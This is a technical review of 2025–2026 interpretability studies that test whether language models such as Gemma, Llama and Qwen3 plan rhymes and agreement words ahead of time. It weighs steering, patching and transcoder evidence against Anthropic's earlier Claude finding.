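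The autoencoders are a more limited tool than the cross-layer transcoder used on Claude. They have far fewer features, about 426,000 in total, and describe only the MLP layers' outputs. They would miss information that attention heads carry to the line break unless an MLP layer there also represents it. The researchers also used autoencoders trained on the base model to study the tuned one. They cite earlier evidence that this usually works, but the autoencoders could miss a feature that tuning changed.

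The pipeline also suppresses only one layer's cluster at a time. If several layers wrote "habit" at the line break, suppressing one cluster would leave the others in place, and the line might not change.

The first criterion could miss a plan for a sound. If Gemma settled on the ending "-abit" at the line break and chose the word only at the end, the early feature's top tokens might be word fragments and might not include "habit". This is a realistic possibility because the circuit for "habit" did contain sound features. In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) notes the same weakness in his own search for features that point to rhyme words.

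The test requires the next token to change, but Claude's plan for the carrot line could still pass. Maar and colleagues quote Claude's two versions of the line, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit" and, with "rabbit" suppressed, "His hunger was a powerful habit". The plan would fail at the first word, because the first three words are the same in both versions. But the pipeline tests every word in the line, and the plan could pass at "like", because that word, "starving" and "rabbit" all change.

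The requirement excludes a plan that fixes the last word without influencing the words before it. This would be forward planning without backward planning, and the pipeline could label it as improvisation, because step 5 gives that label to any feature that affects the future token without meeting the second criterion earlier. The report that "habit" features mattered only at the final token is evidence against such a plan in Gemma, but it is based on manual inspection and gives no figures.

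The code results are some evidence that the pipeline can find planning features in this model, but the evidence is weaker because the "find" feature passed the same test.

On this couplet, the pipeline found no group of features that pointed to "habit" early and also shaped the words leading up to it, as the "rabbit" features did in Claude. This is evidence against backward planning for a particular word in Gemma, but much weaker evidence about whether the model had already selected a sound, or had stored its choice in a form the autoencoders do not capture.

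Nainani and colleagues appear not to have revised the paper since August 2025, and nobody seems to have published a reply. Hanna and Ameisen mention the paper in half a sentence, as a search for planning circuits in code. The couplet result can also be tested without features. Jacopin later patched the line break in the base version of Gemma, using other poems, and the rhyme hardly ever followed the patch.

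## January 2026: steering the rhyme in 23 open models

Steering needs no transcoder, so researchers can use it on any model whose weights are public. Maar and colleagues used it to look for rhyme planning in 23 models from four families: Google's Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3. The smallest models have 1 billion parameters, and for most families they tested both base and instruction-tuned versions.

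In their application for the project on Manifund, a website where small projects raise money, Maar and colleagues complained that Anthropic had given a single piece of evidence about Claude, for a single prompt. This is a little unfair, because Anthropic also injected words into 25 poems. But it did not measure how well a line leads up to its rhyme, which Maar and colleagues set out to do in many models. The application listed models of up to 70 billion parameters, yet the computing for the project cost only 600 to 800 dollars.

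### A vector for a rhyme

Maar and colleagues chose ten rhyme families, groups of words with the same ending sound, such as -ight, -ake or -oat. For each family, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 105 first lines of couplets. The researchers used 85 of these to compute steering vectors and kept 20 for testing. In some families, too many of the 85 lines ended in the same word, so the researchers replaced all 85 with a new set that had five lines ending in each of 17 words. A vector computed from the unbalanced set might have represented the word "night" instead of the sound it shares with "kite".

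To steer from family A to family B, they ran the model on the 85 lines from each family and saved the activations at one layer and one token. If h̄(A) and h̄(B) are the two averages, the steering vector is

d = h̄(B) − h̄(A)

They then gave the model a test line from family A and changed its activations h at the same layer and token to

h′ = h + 1.5 d

The model wrote the second line with only this change in place. A multiplier of 1 would move the average for family A exactly to the average for family B. The multiplier of 1.5 moves it 50% further, which helps if the model's later layers respond weakly.

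The researchers did this for 20 pairs of families at two tokens, the last word of the first line and the newline after it. They tried many layers and mostly report the best layer for each model, which makes the results look slightly better.

### Steering at the last word

Steering at the last-word token changed the rhyme in every model, usually at one of the lower layers. In most models, steered lines ended in the target rhyme family about as often as unsteered lines ended in the correct one. The exceptions were the base versions of Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, which rhyme poorly even without steering. Larger models generally rhymed more reliably than smaller ones, and instruction-tuned models more reliably than base models.

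The vector doesn't seem to work just by swapping word fragments. If a model split "night" and "light" into pieces and both words ended in the same token, the vector might replace that token with another one. But about half of the rhyming words are single tokens in Llama and Qwen, and 72% are in Gemma 2. When Maar and colleagues repeated the analysis using only first lines whose last word is a single token in all the models, the results hardly changed.

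A new rhyme at the end of the line doesn't rule out improvisation, because the model could attend to the altered token just before it writes the last word. The researchers therefore needed to check whether the earlier words in the line had also changed to lead up to the new rhyme.

### The regeneration test

One of their examples begins with the line "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick". The instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B continues:

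*And stood for years, enduring every trick*

For the regeneration test, the model is given only "And stood for years, enduring every" and must supply the missing word. Without the first line, nothing prompts it to rhyme with "brick", so if it still tends to choose a word ending in -ick, the wording of the line itself must make that sound more likely.

"Trick" is not an obvious ending here, and a reader might well guess "storm". When the researchers steered the model towards -ain, it favoured the ending "enduring sun and rain", where "rain" is almost the only word that comes to mind after "enduring sun and". In this couplet, the steered line seems to set up its rhyme better than the original.

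Some rhyme sounds are common enough that a model will produce them by chance, so the test needs a chance level. Maar and colleagues calculated it by measuring how often the regenerated word belonged to each of the other nine families and averaging the rates. In an invented example, lines written after an -ight opening regenerate an -ight word 40% of the time and a word from the other nine families 18% of the time in total, so the chance level is 18 / 9 = 2%. It can never exceed about 11%, because the nine rates add up to at most 100%.

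This baseline is fair when averaged over all ten families. It can mislead for a single family, because a common sound like -ight will exceed the average of the others even in lines not written to rhyme with it.

Without any steering, all 23 models regenerated the correct rhyme family more often than chance. When the researchers had steered a line towards a new family, the models regenerated that family nearly as often as they regenerated the original family of an unsteered line. In Gemma 3 27B, the two rates were also close for individual families, so a few easy sounds do not explain the match.

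A line can also pass the test because it shares a topic with the first line. If the first line ends in "night", the second may be about stars or lamps and may well end in "bright", whether or not the model planned a rhyme. The chance level does not account for this. The steered lines help separate topic from rhyme, because the first line stays the same and only the vector points to the new family. The vector might carry some meaning as well as sound if many words in a family have related meanings. But averaging over 17 different words should remove much of this, and the words in -ip or -oat have no obvious shared topic.

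The regeneration test is therefore the study's best evidence for backward planning. Its unsteered version also does not depend on any choice of layer, token or multiplier.

### Where the line begins to change

Maar and colleagues also measured when the vector starts to affect the second line. They ran the model on the same couplet with and without steering and compared its predictions at each token. If each run had instead generated its own second line, one changed word early on would have altered all the later predictions, even if the vector had no further influence.

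They first counted the tokens at which the most likely next token differed between the two runs. They also measured how far apart the predictions were overall. If p(w) and q(w) are the probabilities of a token w without and with steering, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is

D = Σ p(w) log(p(w) / q(w))

summed over the vocabulary. They counted a divergence above 1 as high. With natural logarithms, D would be 1 if the unsteered model were certain of a token to which the steered model gave 37%.

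In one example, a vector steered Gemma 3 27B's rhyme from -ee to -ight. After the line's first word, "Now", the unsteered model's top prediction was "it" and the steered model's was "all", although their probabilities were still similar. By the comma later in the line, the probabilities clearly differed, so the vector was influencing the line well before its last word.

Larger and instruction-tuned models generally showed more of these differences. The position of the first difference in the line varied much less with size. An early difference did not necessarily mean better verse, since the models sometimes produced a suitable rhyme word before the line had reached a natural end.

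### The newline in two Gemma models

The Claude study located the plan at the newline. When Maar and colleagues steered at that position, they found a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, in both the base and instruction-tuned versions. The effect appeared in the middle layers and was somewhat weaker than when they steered at the last word, but the regeneration rates and other measures were similar.

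A single observation supports the idea that Gemma 2 9B normally stores the rhyme at the newline. One sparse autoencoder feature in the model responds to words rhyming with "night". In a sample of 100 couplets with that rhyme, run without any steering, the feature was also regularly active at the newline after the first line, but not at the newline after the second, where there was no rhyme left to plan. A comparable feature in Llama 3.1 8B responded to the words but not to the newline, which fits the failure of newline steering in that model.

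Researchers can also steer with the autoencoder features directly. When the first line ended in "weep", adding the difference between the "night" and "deep" features at the newline in Gemma 2 9B produced the new rhyme in 832 of 1,000 samples. This test used only one prompt, but it shows that the result does not depend on averaging activations.

Gemma 3 27B can also get the rhyme directly from the last word, without the newline. The researchers prevented later tokens from attending to the last word, the newline or both. Blocking both badly damaged the rhyming. When they blocked only one, the model still rhymed and planned well, though its regeneration rate was highest with both available. Steering at the newline is probably weaker because some information about the original rhyme bypasses it. A patching study in May 2026 examined how the model uses the two positions.

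The stored information also seems to concern the sound more than the word. Maar and colleagues tried to steer the two Gemma models toward either "night" or "light". Because these words rhyme, a vector for the sound would not favor either one. They computed a vector at the newline from couplets that strongly suggested one word or the other, and tested it on a line ending in "tight". It changed the probability of the chosen word by at most 20% in Gemma 2 9B and 50% in Gemma 3 27B. By contrast, when Lindsey and colleagues injected "green" into Claude, it usually wrote "green". The Gemma vectors came from only a few prompts, so they may have been poor, but the experiment gives no good evidence that Gemma 2 9B plans a particular word.

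### Two attention heads

If the model stores a rhyme at the end of the first line, some part of the model must carry that information to the second. In the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues identified two attention heads, L30H3 and L31H15, that read from the direction of the steering vector. They tested these heads at points in four couplets where steering strongly changed the model's next token.

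At each point, they measured the difference between the scores of two tokens: the first token of the steered ending and the first token of the original ending. A positive difference favours the steered ending. They then turned steering off and patched in only the activations that the two heads had had in the steered run. The share of the steering effect that this recovers is

(patched − unsteered) / (steered − unsteered)

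In the "brick" couplet the two tokens are "sun" and "every". Without steering the difference was −2.6, so "every" was about 13 times as likely as "sun". With steering it was 5.48, so "sun" was about 240 times as likely as "every". Patching the two heads gave 4.61, which recovered 7.21 of the total change of 8.08, or 89%.

| Original ending → steered ending | Unsteered | Steered | Two heads patched | Share recovered |
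|---|---|---|---|---|
| every trick → sun and rain | −2.6 | 5.48 | 4.61 | 89% |
| in vain → quite sick | −3.37 | 4.77 | 1.47 | 59% |
| where true joy will sing → bathed in golden light | −14.5 | 3.39 | 2.06 | 93% |
| day and the night → the ages they sing | −4.94 | 0.93 | −1.07 | 66% |

In the last couplet, patching the heads produced much of the effect, but the original ending remained more likely.

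Throughout the second line, both heads attend only to the last word of the first line and to the newline, but they contribute much to the prediction only at certain points, usually near the end of the line. MLP layers 30 to 39 then turn what the heads have copied into predictions of particular words. The plan is separate from its use here, because the rhyme is available throughout the line and the model uses it when it becomes relevant.

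This identifies the heads that read the stored rhyme, which is part of what the attribution graph for Claude left out. But the researchers used only four couplets and picked the points where steering had a large effect. They also tested whether the heads' steered activations were enough to change the ending, not whether the model would stop rhyming without them.

### Articles and verbs

Maar and colleagues then moved from poems to questions with answers such as "an eye". They paired each noun that begins with a vowel with one that begins with a consonant, such as "eye" with "heart" or "elephant" with "whale", and computed steering vectors from questions about each noun. They steered the model at the end of a question, before it began its answer.

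In all 23 models, steering towards "heart" made that answer more common and shifted the article from "an" to "a". The researchers take this as evidence of backward planning.

Steering had a weaker effect than it did in poetry. When a question clearly pointed to one noun, steering produced the other noun much less often than questions pointing to that other noun did. Steering worked better on neutral questions such as "What large mammal is endangered?", which either noun could plausibly answer. The rhyme heads in Gemma 2 9B contributed little on this task, while a different head, L39H13, seemed important.

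The article result also has a simpler explanation. Every question about an eye leads to "an", and every question about a heart leads to "a", so a vector computed from these questions may encode the article separately from the noun. Steering with that vector could then change both words without the noun influencing the article.

A small experiment on verbs in Gemma 3 27B shows why this matters. The model read "There were 7 keys but 4 were lost. How many keys are left?" and had to complete "Now there", normally with "are 3". In other questions the answer was 1, so the verb had to be "is". The researchers steered the model between the two kinds of question at the question mark.

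Steering from 1 towards 3 changed the verb to "are" in 52.8% of cases but never changed the number to 3, so the vector seems to have contained the verb form but not the number. Steering from 3 towards 1 changed the verb in 9.4% of cases and the number in 9.0%. On the question about the keys, the model wrote "is" in 93% of samples and "1" in 58%. When the researchers instead typed "is" into the prompt, the model never wrote "1", so the vector must have influenced the number in some way besides changing the verb.

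This sensible control supports the view that the vector sometimes carries the answer. But there were only ten test questions of each kind, and if the keys question was one of them, it alone would account for nearly all of the 9.4%. Maar and colleagues call this evidence suggestive, which seems right.

### Universal from one billion parameters

Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is "a universal mechanism", present in models with as few as 1 billion parameters. They use "implicit planning" to mean that a model chooses one token in preparation for a later one.

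The claim is well supported as far as behaviour goes. All 23 models beat chance on the regeneration test, and steering shifted both the rhymes and the words before them. The models come from only three companies and share much of their design, so "universal" is a strong word, but the sample is far broader than one couplet in Claude.

The claim about the mechanism goes further than the evidence. The position that controls the rhyme varies between models, the question task uses different heads from the rhyming task, and the researchers traced the rhyme heads in only one model. In Trott's terms, the models match in function but not clearly in position. Researchers also disagree about whether control from the last word should count as planning, as later studies made clear.

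The result does not necessarily contradict Nainani and colleagues. They searched for features pointing to "habit" and could have missed a plan for a sound. The weak control over "night" and "light" in much larger Gemma models makes such a plan more plausible.

### Vector sizes and a second run

In September 2026, Jacopin objected that the same multiplier does not produce the same push in every model. He computed rhyme vectors in three small models and found that their lengths, written ‖d‖, differed greatly. A multiplier of 1.5 therefore adds very different amounts to the activations:

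| Model | Length of d | Length of 1.5 d |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11.5 | 17.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 116.1 | 174.2 |

Jacopin describes the variation as tenfold, which is the ratio between the Gemma model and the larger Llama. The variation is 29-fold between the Gemma model and the smaller Llama. If one model seems easier to steer than another, the reason may just be that it was steered more strongly.

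The lengths alone don't settle this, because activations can be much larger in some models than in others, and a change of 174 may be modest where they are large. Each vector's length is the distance between the averages of two rhyme families, and every model received a push of one and a half times that distance, so by that measure the pushes were equal. To find out which measure matters, researchers would have to report each vector's size relative to the surrounding activations and try several multipliers in every model. That would also show whether the newline is inactive in the other models or the push was just too weak.

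Jacopin also reran the steering on Llama 3.2 3B. With a multiplier of 1.5, the share of lines that rhymed fell from 60% to 30%. Six lines changed, all from rhyming to not rhyming, which implies a test set of 20 lines. If steering had no effect, six changes would all go in the same direction by chance about once in 32 tries. In Gemma 2 2B, steering with a multiplier of 1 raised the share of lines that rhymed by 20 percentage points. The two models still responded in opposite directions when he matched the length of the added vector.

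Jacopin describes the Llama result as a reproduction of the headline finding with the exact protocol, but his test differs from that of Maar and colleagues in two important ways. He steered at a layer about 80% of the way through each model, while they chose the best layer for each model, which for the last word was usually much earlier. He also reports the overall rate of rhyming, while their main measure is how often the line ends in the target rhyme family. If the vector changes an ending in "bright" to one in "lake", Maar and colleagues count a success, but Jacopin counts a failure if his measure requires a rhyme with the first line. The fall to 30% could therefore mean that steering moved the rhymes to the target family, or only that it stopped the lines from rhyming.

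His rerun therefore confirms that these vectors affect rhyming in Llama 3.2 3B, but provides little evidence about whether they make the model rhyme on a chosen sound. The opposite result in Gemma is a good reason to distrust comparisons between models based only on steering, but it does not affect the regeneration test, which uses no vectors. Jacopin also concludes that such vectors can shift a family of rhymes but cannot select a word, which agrees with what Maar and colleagues found for "night" and "light".

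### Shared authors

The study is not fully independent of Anthropic's, as the two papers share one author, Callum McDougall. The work began in a research training programme under Neel Nanda, another of its four authors. Nanda wrote on Manifund that it was useful to validate that findings from "very fancy techniques can be reproduced with very simple ones". Michael Hanna, who was studying the same question with transcoders, commented on a draft.

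These connections could have shaped what the researchers looked for and how they interpreted it, but they matter less for the measurements. Maar and colleagues used different models, a different way of intervening and a new test of the finished lines, so a fault in Anthropic's transcoder could not have affected their results.

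## April 2026: rhyming circuits in Qwen3 models of 0.6B to 14B parameters

Maar and colleagues steered 23 models without using a transcoder, but traced the route from the first line to the rhyme in only one. Of the replications of the rhyme finding, Hanna and Ameisen's is the closest in method to the Claude study because it also uses attribution graphs and feature interventions.

The Qwen3 study used five instruction-tuned models, with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, and added the 32-billion version for tests that needed only a model's output. It used a separate transcoder for each layer, with 163,840 features per transcoder, whereas the Claude study used a cross-layer transcoder. It found clear signs of planning in phrases of two or three words, then far fewer in couplets.

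### "A" or "an"

The first task gives the model a description such as "Someone who handles financial records is". If the model has not yet selected "accountant" when it predicts the article, its best prediction is "a", because "a" is much more common than "an" in English.

Of the 458 descriptions in the dataset, 353 call for "a" and 105 for "an". A model that always wrote "a" would be right 77% of the time, so the researchers report recall for each article, which is how often the model wrote that article when it was the correct one. All five models had a recall above 0.8 for "a". For "an", the two smallest models had a recall of zero, the 4B model did better, the 8B model did better still, and only the 14B model exceeded 0.8.

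When the researchers supplied the correct article, even the small models produced the expected noun fairly often, and models above 4B did so more than 80% of the time. So the small models could often produce the noun, but they failed because they did not use it to choose the article.

### Removing and amplifying "accountant"

In the 14B model's graph for this sentence, features for accountants and accounting are active at "is", the last token of the prompt. They feed into features that promote "an" as the next token. Like Claude's "rabbit" features, the accounting features respond to their subject in many kinds of text, not only when the model is about to write the word.

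To test such features across the whole dataset, the researchers needed a rule for finding them. A feature counted as a planning feature if it was active at "is" and either promoted the expected noun (or its first few letters) or had that noun in at least five of its ten top texts. If z is the list of feature activations at a layer and z′ is the edited list, the intervention adds

W_dec (z′ − z)

to the output of the real MLP layer. Everything else in that output stays as it was, including whatever the transcoder fails to capture.

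The researchers set a model's planning features to zero where it had chosen the correct article, and multiplied them by five where it had chosen the wrong one. Zeroing the features made the models less likely to write "an" where it was correct, and amplifying them made the models much more likely to write "an" where they had missed it. Zeroing the same number of random features sometimes reduced accuracy too, but amplifying random features did not help.

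Amplification also worked in the 4B and 8B models, which suggests that they have the same mechanism but often fail to activate it. Consistent with this, both models had far fewer planning features active when they got "an" wrong than when they got it right. The two smallest models had few in either case, and the 14B model had many in both.

Neither intervention had much effect in the cases that called for "a". This makes sense if "a" is the default and the noun matters only when the model has to depart from it, but it means the evidence for backward planning comes from under a quarter of the examples.

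There is also a less interesting way to get the same result. Suppose a feature has activation a and writes the vector d, and the model scores the two articles with the vectors u_an and u_a. Leaving aside the final rescaling, the feature directly adds

a · d · (u_an − u_a)

to the lead of "an" over "a". The "accountant" vector might simply resemble the vector for "an", in which case amplifying it would produce "an" without any intermediate step. The researchers therefore repeated the interventions while holding all other features at their original values, which left only the direct contribution. Zeroing now did much less damage, and amplification hurt about as often as it helped. Most of the effect must therefore pass through other features, such as those that promote "an".

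This is better evidence than the article test by Maar and colleagues, whose steering vectors came from whole questions and could have contained the article itself. But the researchers measured only how these interventions affected the article. Forward planning also requires the features to cause the noun, and a separate experiment supports that. When the researchers amplified the features in unrelated children's stories, the models often went on to write the noun, though less often with "a" or "an" in front of it.

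One could also object that the model treats "an accountant" as a single word and only has to finish it. Hanna and Ameisen reply that models show the same pattern in "there is 1 dog left", which a model is unlikely to treat as a single word. The reply is reasonable, but the plan here still reaches only one token past the next one.

### Verbs, Spanish articles and Chinese measure words

That example comes from the second of three agreement tasks. In each one, a short function word has to match a content word that comes after it:

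| Task | Example | Size of dataset | Recall of the less common form |
|---|---|---|---|
| a / an | Someone who handles financial records is *an accountant* | 458 | "an": zero in the two smallest models, above 0.8 at 14B |
| is / are | There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there *is 1* | 360 | "is": poor below 8B, perfect from 8B upwards |
| el / la | El animal marino con ocho tentáculos es *el pulpo* | 411 | "la": rises with size but never exceeds 0.6 |

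In the verb task, the small models could do the subtraction but still wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog". The 14B and 32B models were more sensitive to grammar. When the researchers supplied "is" where the answer was not 1, these models tended to write "1", so the verb was determining the number instead of the number determining the verb.

The planning features in the Spanish task responded to English words such as "octopus", which have no grammatical gender. There were few of these features, and changing them had little effect. The researchers suspect that Qwen3 is not very capable in languages other than English and Chinese.

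They therefore also tried Chinese, which puts a measure word between a number and a noun, like "head" in "four head of cattle". They replaced the noun features of one sentence with those of another and checked whether the measure word changed to match, using only ten sentences. Success generally rose with model size, from 20% to 52.2%. When they held the other features fixed, the effect was about half as large. Part of the effect may therefore be direct, perhaps because some measure words are close in meaning to their nouns.

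A model can evidently plan in some kinds of phrase but not others. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that a model learns these planning abilities one at a time, starting with the ones that are needed often and most improve its predictions.

### From "stayed" to "laid"

For the couplets, Qwen3 32B wrote 985 first lines on 43 topics, such as first love, food and the passage of time. According to the appendix, the researchers sampled five lines per prompt, which would give only 215 lines for 43 topics, so the published description must leave something out. Each model then wrote a second line, choosing the most likely token at every step. The researchers used a pronouncing dictionary to check whether the last words matched in their vowel and final consonants.

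The 14B model rhymed about 60% of the time, and the smaller models did worse. When words that shared only a vowel sound also counted, such as "craze" and "page", the 14B model reached 80%. After "Two hearts entwined where vows take root", the 14B model wrote "A love that grows in tender fruit", while the 0.6B model wrote "And where the stars are born, they sing". A good couplet like the 14B model's is not evidence of a plan, because although "grows" seems to prepare for "fruit", "root" also suggests both words.

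The researchers drew graphs for up to 100 successful couplets per model, tracing the rhyme word back to its causes. In one of them, the first line is "Fury burns where calm once stayed" and the 14B model continues "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". The graph and the follow-up tests suggest this sequence:

1. At the end of the first line, some features mark the end of a line of poetry and others represent the sound of "-ayed".
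2. The model begins the second line with little sign of a plan for its ending.
3. About halfway through, features become active that normally precede the end of a line by a few tokens.
4. These cause attention heads to look back to the end of the first line, where the end-of-line features attract them, and to copy the "-ayed" features into the second line.
5. The "-ayed" features stay active until the model writes "laid". End-of-line features then make it finish the line.

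The early features in Claude represented particular words, but those in Qwen3 represent a sound, which the model retrieves only well into the line.

### Tests of the rhyming circuit

Attribution graphs cannot show why a head attends to a particular earlier token, so the fourth step needed separate tests. The researchers classified a feature as end-of-line if at least seven of its ten strongest activations came just before a token containing a line break, and as near-end if at least seven came two to four tokens before one.

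| Features | Where the researchers changed them | Multiplier | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-of-line | early in the second line and onwards | 5 | the line ends too soon |
| End-of-line | after the completed couplet and onwards | −5 | the line runs on |
| End-of-line | at the end of the first line | −5 | the rhyme rate falls below 20% |
| Near-end | early in the second line and onwards | 5 | a rhyme appears more than two tokens early |
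| Near-end | throughout the second line | −5 | the rhyme rate falls below 20% |

The last three results do not hold for the 0.6B model. The tests used only couplets that had rhymed, so the rhyme rate without intervention was 100%. Amplifying the near-end features often made a model rhyme several times in a row, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray".

The researchers also identified the five attention heads whose attention to the end of the first line fell most when they suppressed the near-end features. They then redirected these heads' attention from the end of the first line to the first token of the prompt. The rhyme rate fell far below 100% but stayed 20–30% higher than when they suppressed the features. These heads carry part of the rhyme information, and other routes probably carry the rest.

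Multiplying a feature by −5 is a drastic change, and the random-feature controls covered only the "a/an" and "is/are" tasks. Some rhymes could have been lost because any disturbance of that size damages the output, although the researchers saw no loss of fluency. General damage is a less likely explanation for the amplification results, because it would not be expected to produce a rhyme two tokens early.

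### Which token they steered

The researchers then used the sound features to change the rhyme. The position where they steered matters because the Claude result depends on the newline token. The main text describes this position only as "the end of the first line". According to the appendix, they selected the end-of-line features from those active on "the last word of the couplet's first line", which is also the word that sets the rhyme's sound.

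They most likely steered the last-word token, but the paper doesn't give the exact token position. Its example lines have a comma after the last word, and "the end" could include that comma. The paper never names the newline as the steered position.

There may have been no ordinary line break to steer between the couplet's two lines. The printed prompt consists of an instruction to write the next line of a couplet, followed by the first line. In the usual chat format, that first line would end the user's message, and formatting tokens would separate it from the model's reply.

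The experiment therefore replicates the claim that an intervention before the second line can change its rhyme, but not the claim that the newline holds the plan. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) later patched both positions in Qwen3 models and found almost no effect at the newline.

### Steering towards another rhyme

Finding the features for a rhyme was difficult because Qwen3 represents a sound like "-ayed" with separate features for the vowel and the final "d". The researchers looked for features whose top ten tokens were short and varied, with at least seven beginning with the same vowel or ending with the same consonant. They say this rule selects few wrong features but misses a fair number of right ones.

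The researchers multiplied the activations of the original rhyme features by −3, then added the rhyme features of a random couplet with a different sound at seven times their original strength. They found both multipliers by trial and error. In the 8B and 14B models, about 40% of the new lines ended in the new rhyme, or up to 60% when a matching vowel counted as a rhyme.

Hanna and Ameisen compare the 40% rate with steering to the 60% of couplets that rhyme without it. This makes steering look slightly more effective than it is, because they steered only couplets in which the model had already rhymed. Still, a line would seldom end in one particular sound by chance, so the features do influence the rhyme.

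The paper counts this as forward planning, but its definition is easy to satisfy here. A feature for "-ayed" at the word "stayed" describes a word already in the text, and changing it would also change the rhyme of a model that improvised, choosing its rhyme only at the end of the line. It is therefore more important to know whether the model prepares for the rhyme in the words leading up to it.

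### A line that fits either rhyme

Steering changes the words before the rhyme. The researchers counted how many tokens the steered line shared with the original before the two diverged, and compared this with lines sampled at random without steering. Steering changed the line more than random sampling did in the 8B and 14B models, but not in the two smallest models.

To test whether the new wording prepares for the new rhyme, they removed the last word from the original line and the steered line. In an invented example, the original might be "Hope flickers where the shadows …" and the line steered towards "-ight" might be "Hope fades slowly into the …". They gave the model each shortened line with the steering still on. If the steered wording leads up to "-ight", the model should produce an "-ight" word more easily after it than after the original wording.

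The new rhyme was about equally likely in both lines, so a line written for one rhyme could fit another just as well. Only the result for the original line is informative, because a model that always takes the most likely token should complete its own steered line with the same word as before.

With the steering switched off, the models returned to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time when given the steered line and nearly 100% of the time when given the original line. The higher rate is weak evidence that the original wording suited its rhyme better, because the researchers had selected couplets that rhymed, which almost guaranteed a rate near 100%.

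Hanna and Ameisen conclude that "strong backward planning" is lacking, but note a slight trend towards it in the 8B and 14B models. The word "strong" matters because the test could easily miss a weak effect. The average seems to include all the steered lines, but most of them did not end in the new rhyme, so there is no reason to expect their wording to prepare for it. Sevenfold steering towards a sound may also produce that sound whatever the wording.

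The regeneration test used by Maar and colleagues is more sensitive because it removes both the first line and the steering, and the Qwen3 models in their sample passed it. Both results can be true, because a line may make its rhyme somewhat more likely even if this effect disappears when the first line is in the model's context and steering also pushes the model towards a sound.

### "In the night"

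In most couplet graphs for the 14B model, the features behind the rhyme represented sounds. In a small minority, a feature for one specific word was active before the model wrote it. For example, a feature promoting "night" was active before a line ending in "in the night". These cases are closer to what the Claude study found, though over a much shorter distance.

Couplets are poorly suited to testing such features because the first line already pushes the model towards a rhyme. The researchers therefore used fragments of 5 to 15 tokens from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and multiplied the features' activations by three, five or seven. They checked whether each continuation contained the word, whether it was coherent up to the word, and whether the model had adapted the preceding words to suit it.

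A program checked whether the word appeared. Claude Sonnet judged coherence and agreed with the researchers on 80 of 100 examples; its errors were mostly failures to notice incoherent text. The researchers judged adaptation by hand, using 100 examples per model. In one story, a girl named Mia "saw a cat and started to follow it". When the researchers amplified the "night" feature, she "saw a cat in the night". Amplifying the "dream" feature often produced "recurring dream" or "American dream".

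Larger models included the word more often and were better at adapting the text to it, but only about 10% of the 14B model's continuations met all three conditions. These features may also reflect only knowledge of stock phrases. A model that raises the probability of every common phrase ending in "night" will write "in the" without working out how to reach "night". The researchers suggest much the same mechanism and say they are quite uncertain about it. It would satisfy their definition of backward planning, but it is much simpler than composing a whole line to end in "rabbit".

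### Is it scale?

The abstract of an earlier version, *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?*, mentions growth with scale only at the end, while the version published at the ICLR 2026 conference has it in the title. For short phrases, recall of "an" and "is" clearly rises with model size, and these figures don't depend on transcoders.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that planning is hard to learn, so models acquire it only after exhausting simpler ways to improve their predictions. Pretraining may also create little pressure to plan, because a model predicts each token of an existing text and then continues from the real token, even if its prediction was wrong. If it predicts "a" where the text has "an", it still continues from "an" and can get "accountant" right. Reinforcement learning on a model's own output might create more pressure, because the model has to continue from its own mistakes.

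Training matters as well as size. The base versions of the same models were slightly better at choosing "an" than the instruction-tuned versions. On the verb task, only the tuned versions eventually reached high recall of "is", although the base models could also do the arithmetic. The researchers attribute this to training data, since instruction tuning puts more weight on mathematics. Models of equal size from different developers might therefore differ as much.

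The evidence that planning increases with scale is weaker for couplets. The 14B model does most things better than the smaller ones, but it still shows no strong backward planning. The idea that a larger Qwen3 model would plan its lines as Claude does is extrapolated from five models in one family. The researchers did not trace circuits in other families because transcoders for models of similar ability were not available.

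Those transcoders could also explain some of the differences between models in the number of planning features. Hanna published them, one set for each model size, in the collection *Qwen-3 Transcoders* on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, under the username mwhanna. The sets for the 0.6B, 1.7B and 14B models are labelled "lowl0", which normally means that fewer features are active at a time, but the sets for the 4B and 8B models are not. The paper doesn't say whether it used exactly these versions.

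The transcoders could also have missed a plan. Neuronpedia lists the Pile, a general text collection, as the dataset for the 4B set. Transcoders trained on such text might represent chat formatting poorly. If Qwen3 stored a rhyme word in the formatting tokens between the request and the reply, the transcoders might have no feature for it.

Jacopin's work illustrates how much the tool can matter. He steered Qwen3 0.6B towards words in "-ation" with two different cross-layer transcoders. The chosen word reached a probability of 0.9% with one and about 0.00015% with the other. The model and the rhyme sound were the same, but the features he injected also differed. He also cites Hanna and Ameisen as having reproduced rhyme planning with cross-layer transcoders, but they used a different tool, and he overstates their result.

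Poor transcoders could not explain the trend in the articles and verbs, and they are unlikely to explain the successful interventions. They are a more serious concern for the couplets, where the main result is negative.

### Ties to the Claude study

Emmanuel Ameisen of Anthropic also worked on the Claude study, and Michael Hanna did this work in the Anthropic Fellows Program. This replication is also the closest to the original in method, so any mistake that both teams overlook in drawing or reading attribution graphs would affect both studies. A bias towards confirming the earlier finding is less of a worry, because Hanna and Ameisen mostly failed to confirm its most interesting claim, that the plan shapes the whole line.

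Unlike the Claude experiment, this one can be reproduced directly because the models, transcoders and code are public. The researchers estimate that everything runs in about a day on a single H200 GPU.

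## May 2026: patching finds the rhyme carried by the line break in one model of fourteen

Hanna and Ameisen changed Qwen3's rhymes by intervening at the end of the first line, but they did not compare that line's last word with the newline after it. Ma and Rui of Stanford made this comparison in fourteen models and published it at an ICML 2026 workshop. They tested Qwen3 from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, Gemma 3 from 1 to 27 billion, and Llama 3 from 1 to 70 billion. Neither worked on the earlier rhyme studies, and their two main methods, probing and activation patching, do not require a transcoder.

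Several models had information about the coming rhyme at the newline, but patching the newline changed the rhyme only in Gemma 3 27B.

### What a probe reads at the newline

Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 1,200 couplets for the probes. Ma and Rui removed the second lines, let each model write its own by always choosing the most likely token, and saved the activations. They trained the probes on 1,000 couplets and tested them on the other 200. From the vector h at one layer and one token, a probe computes

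softmax(W h + b)

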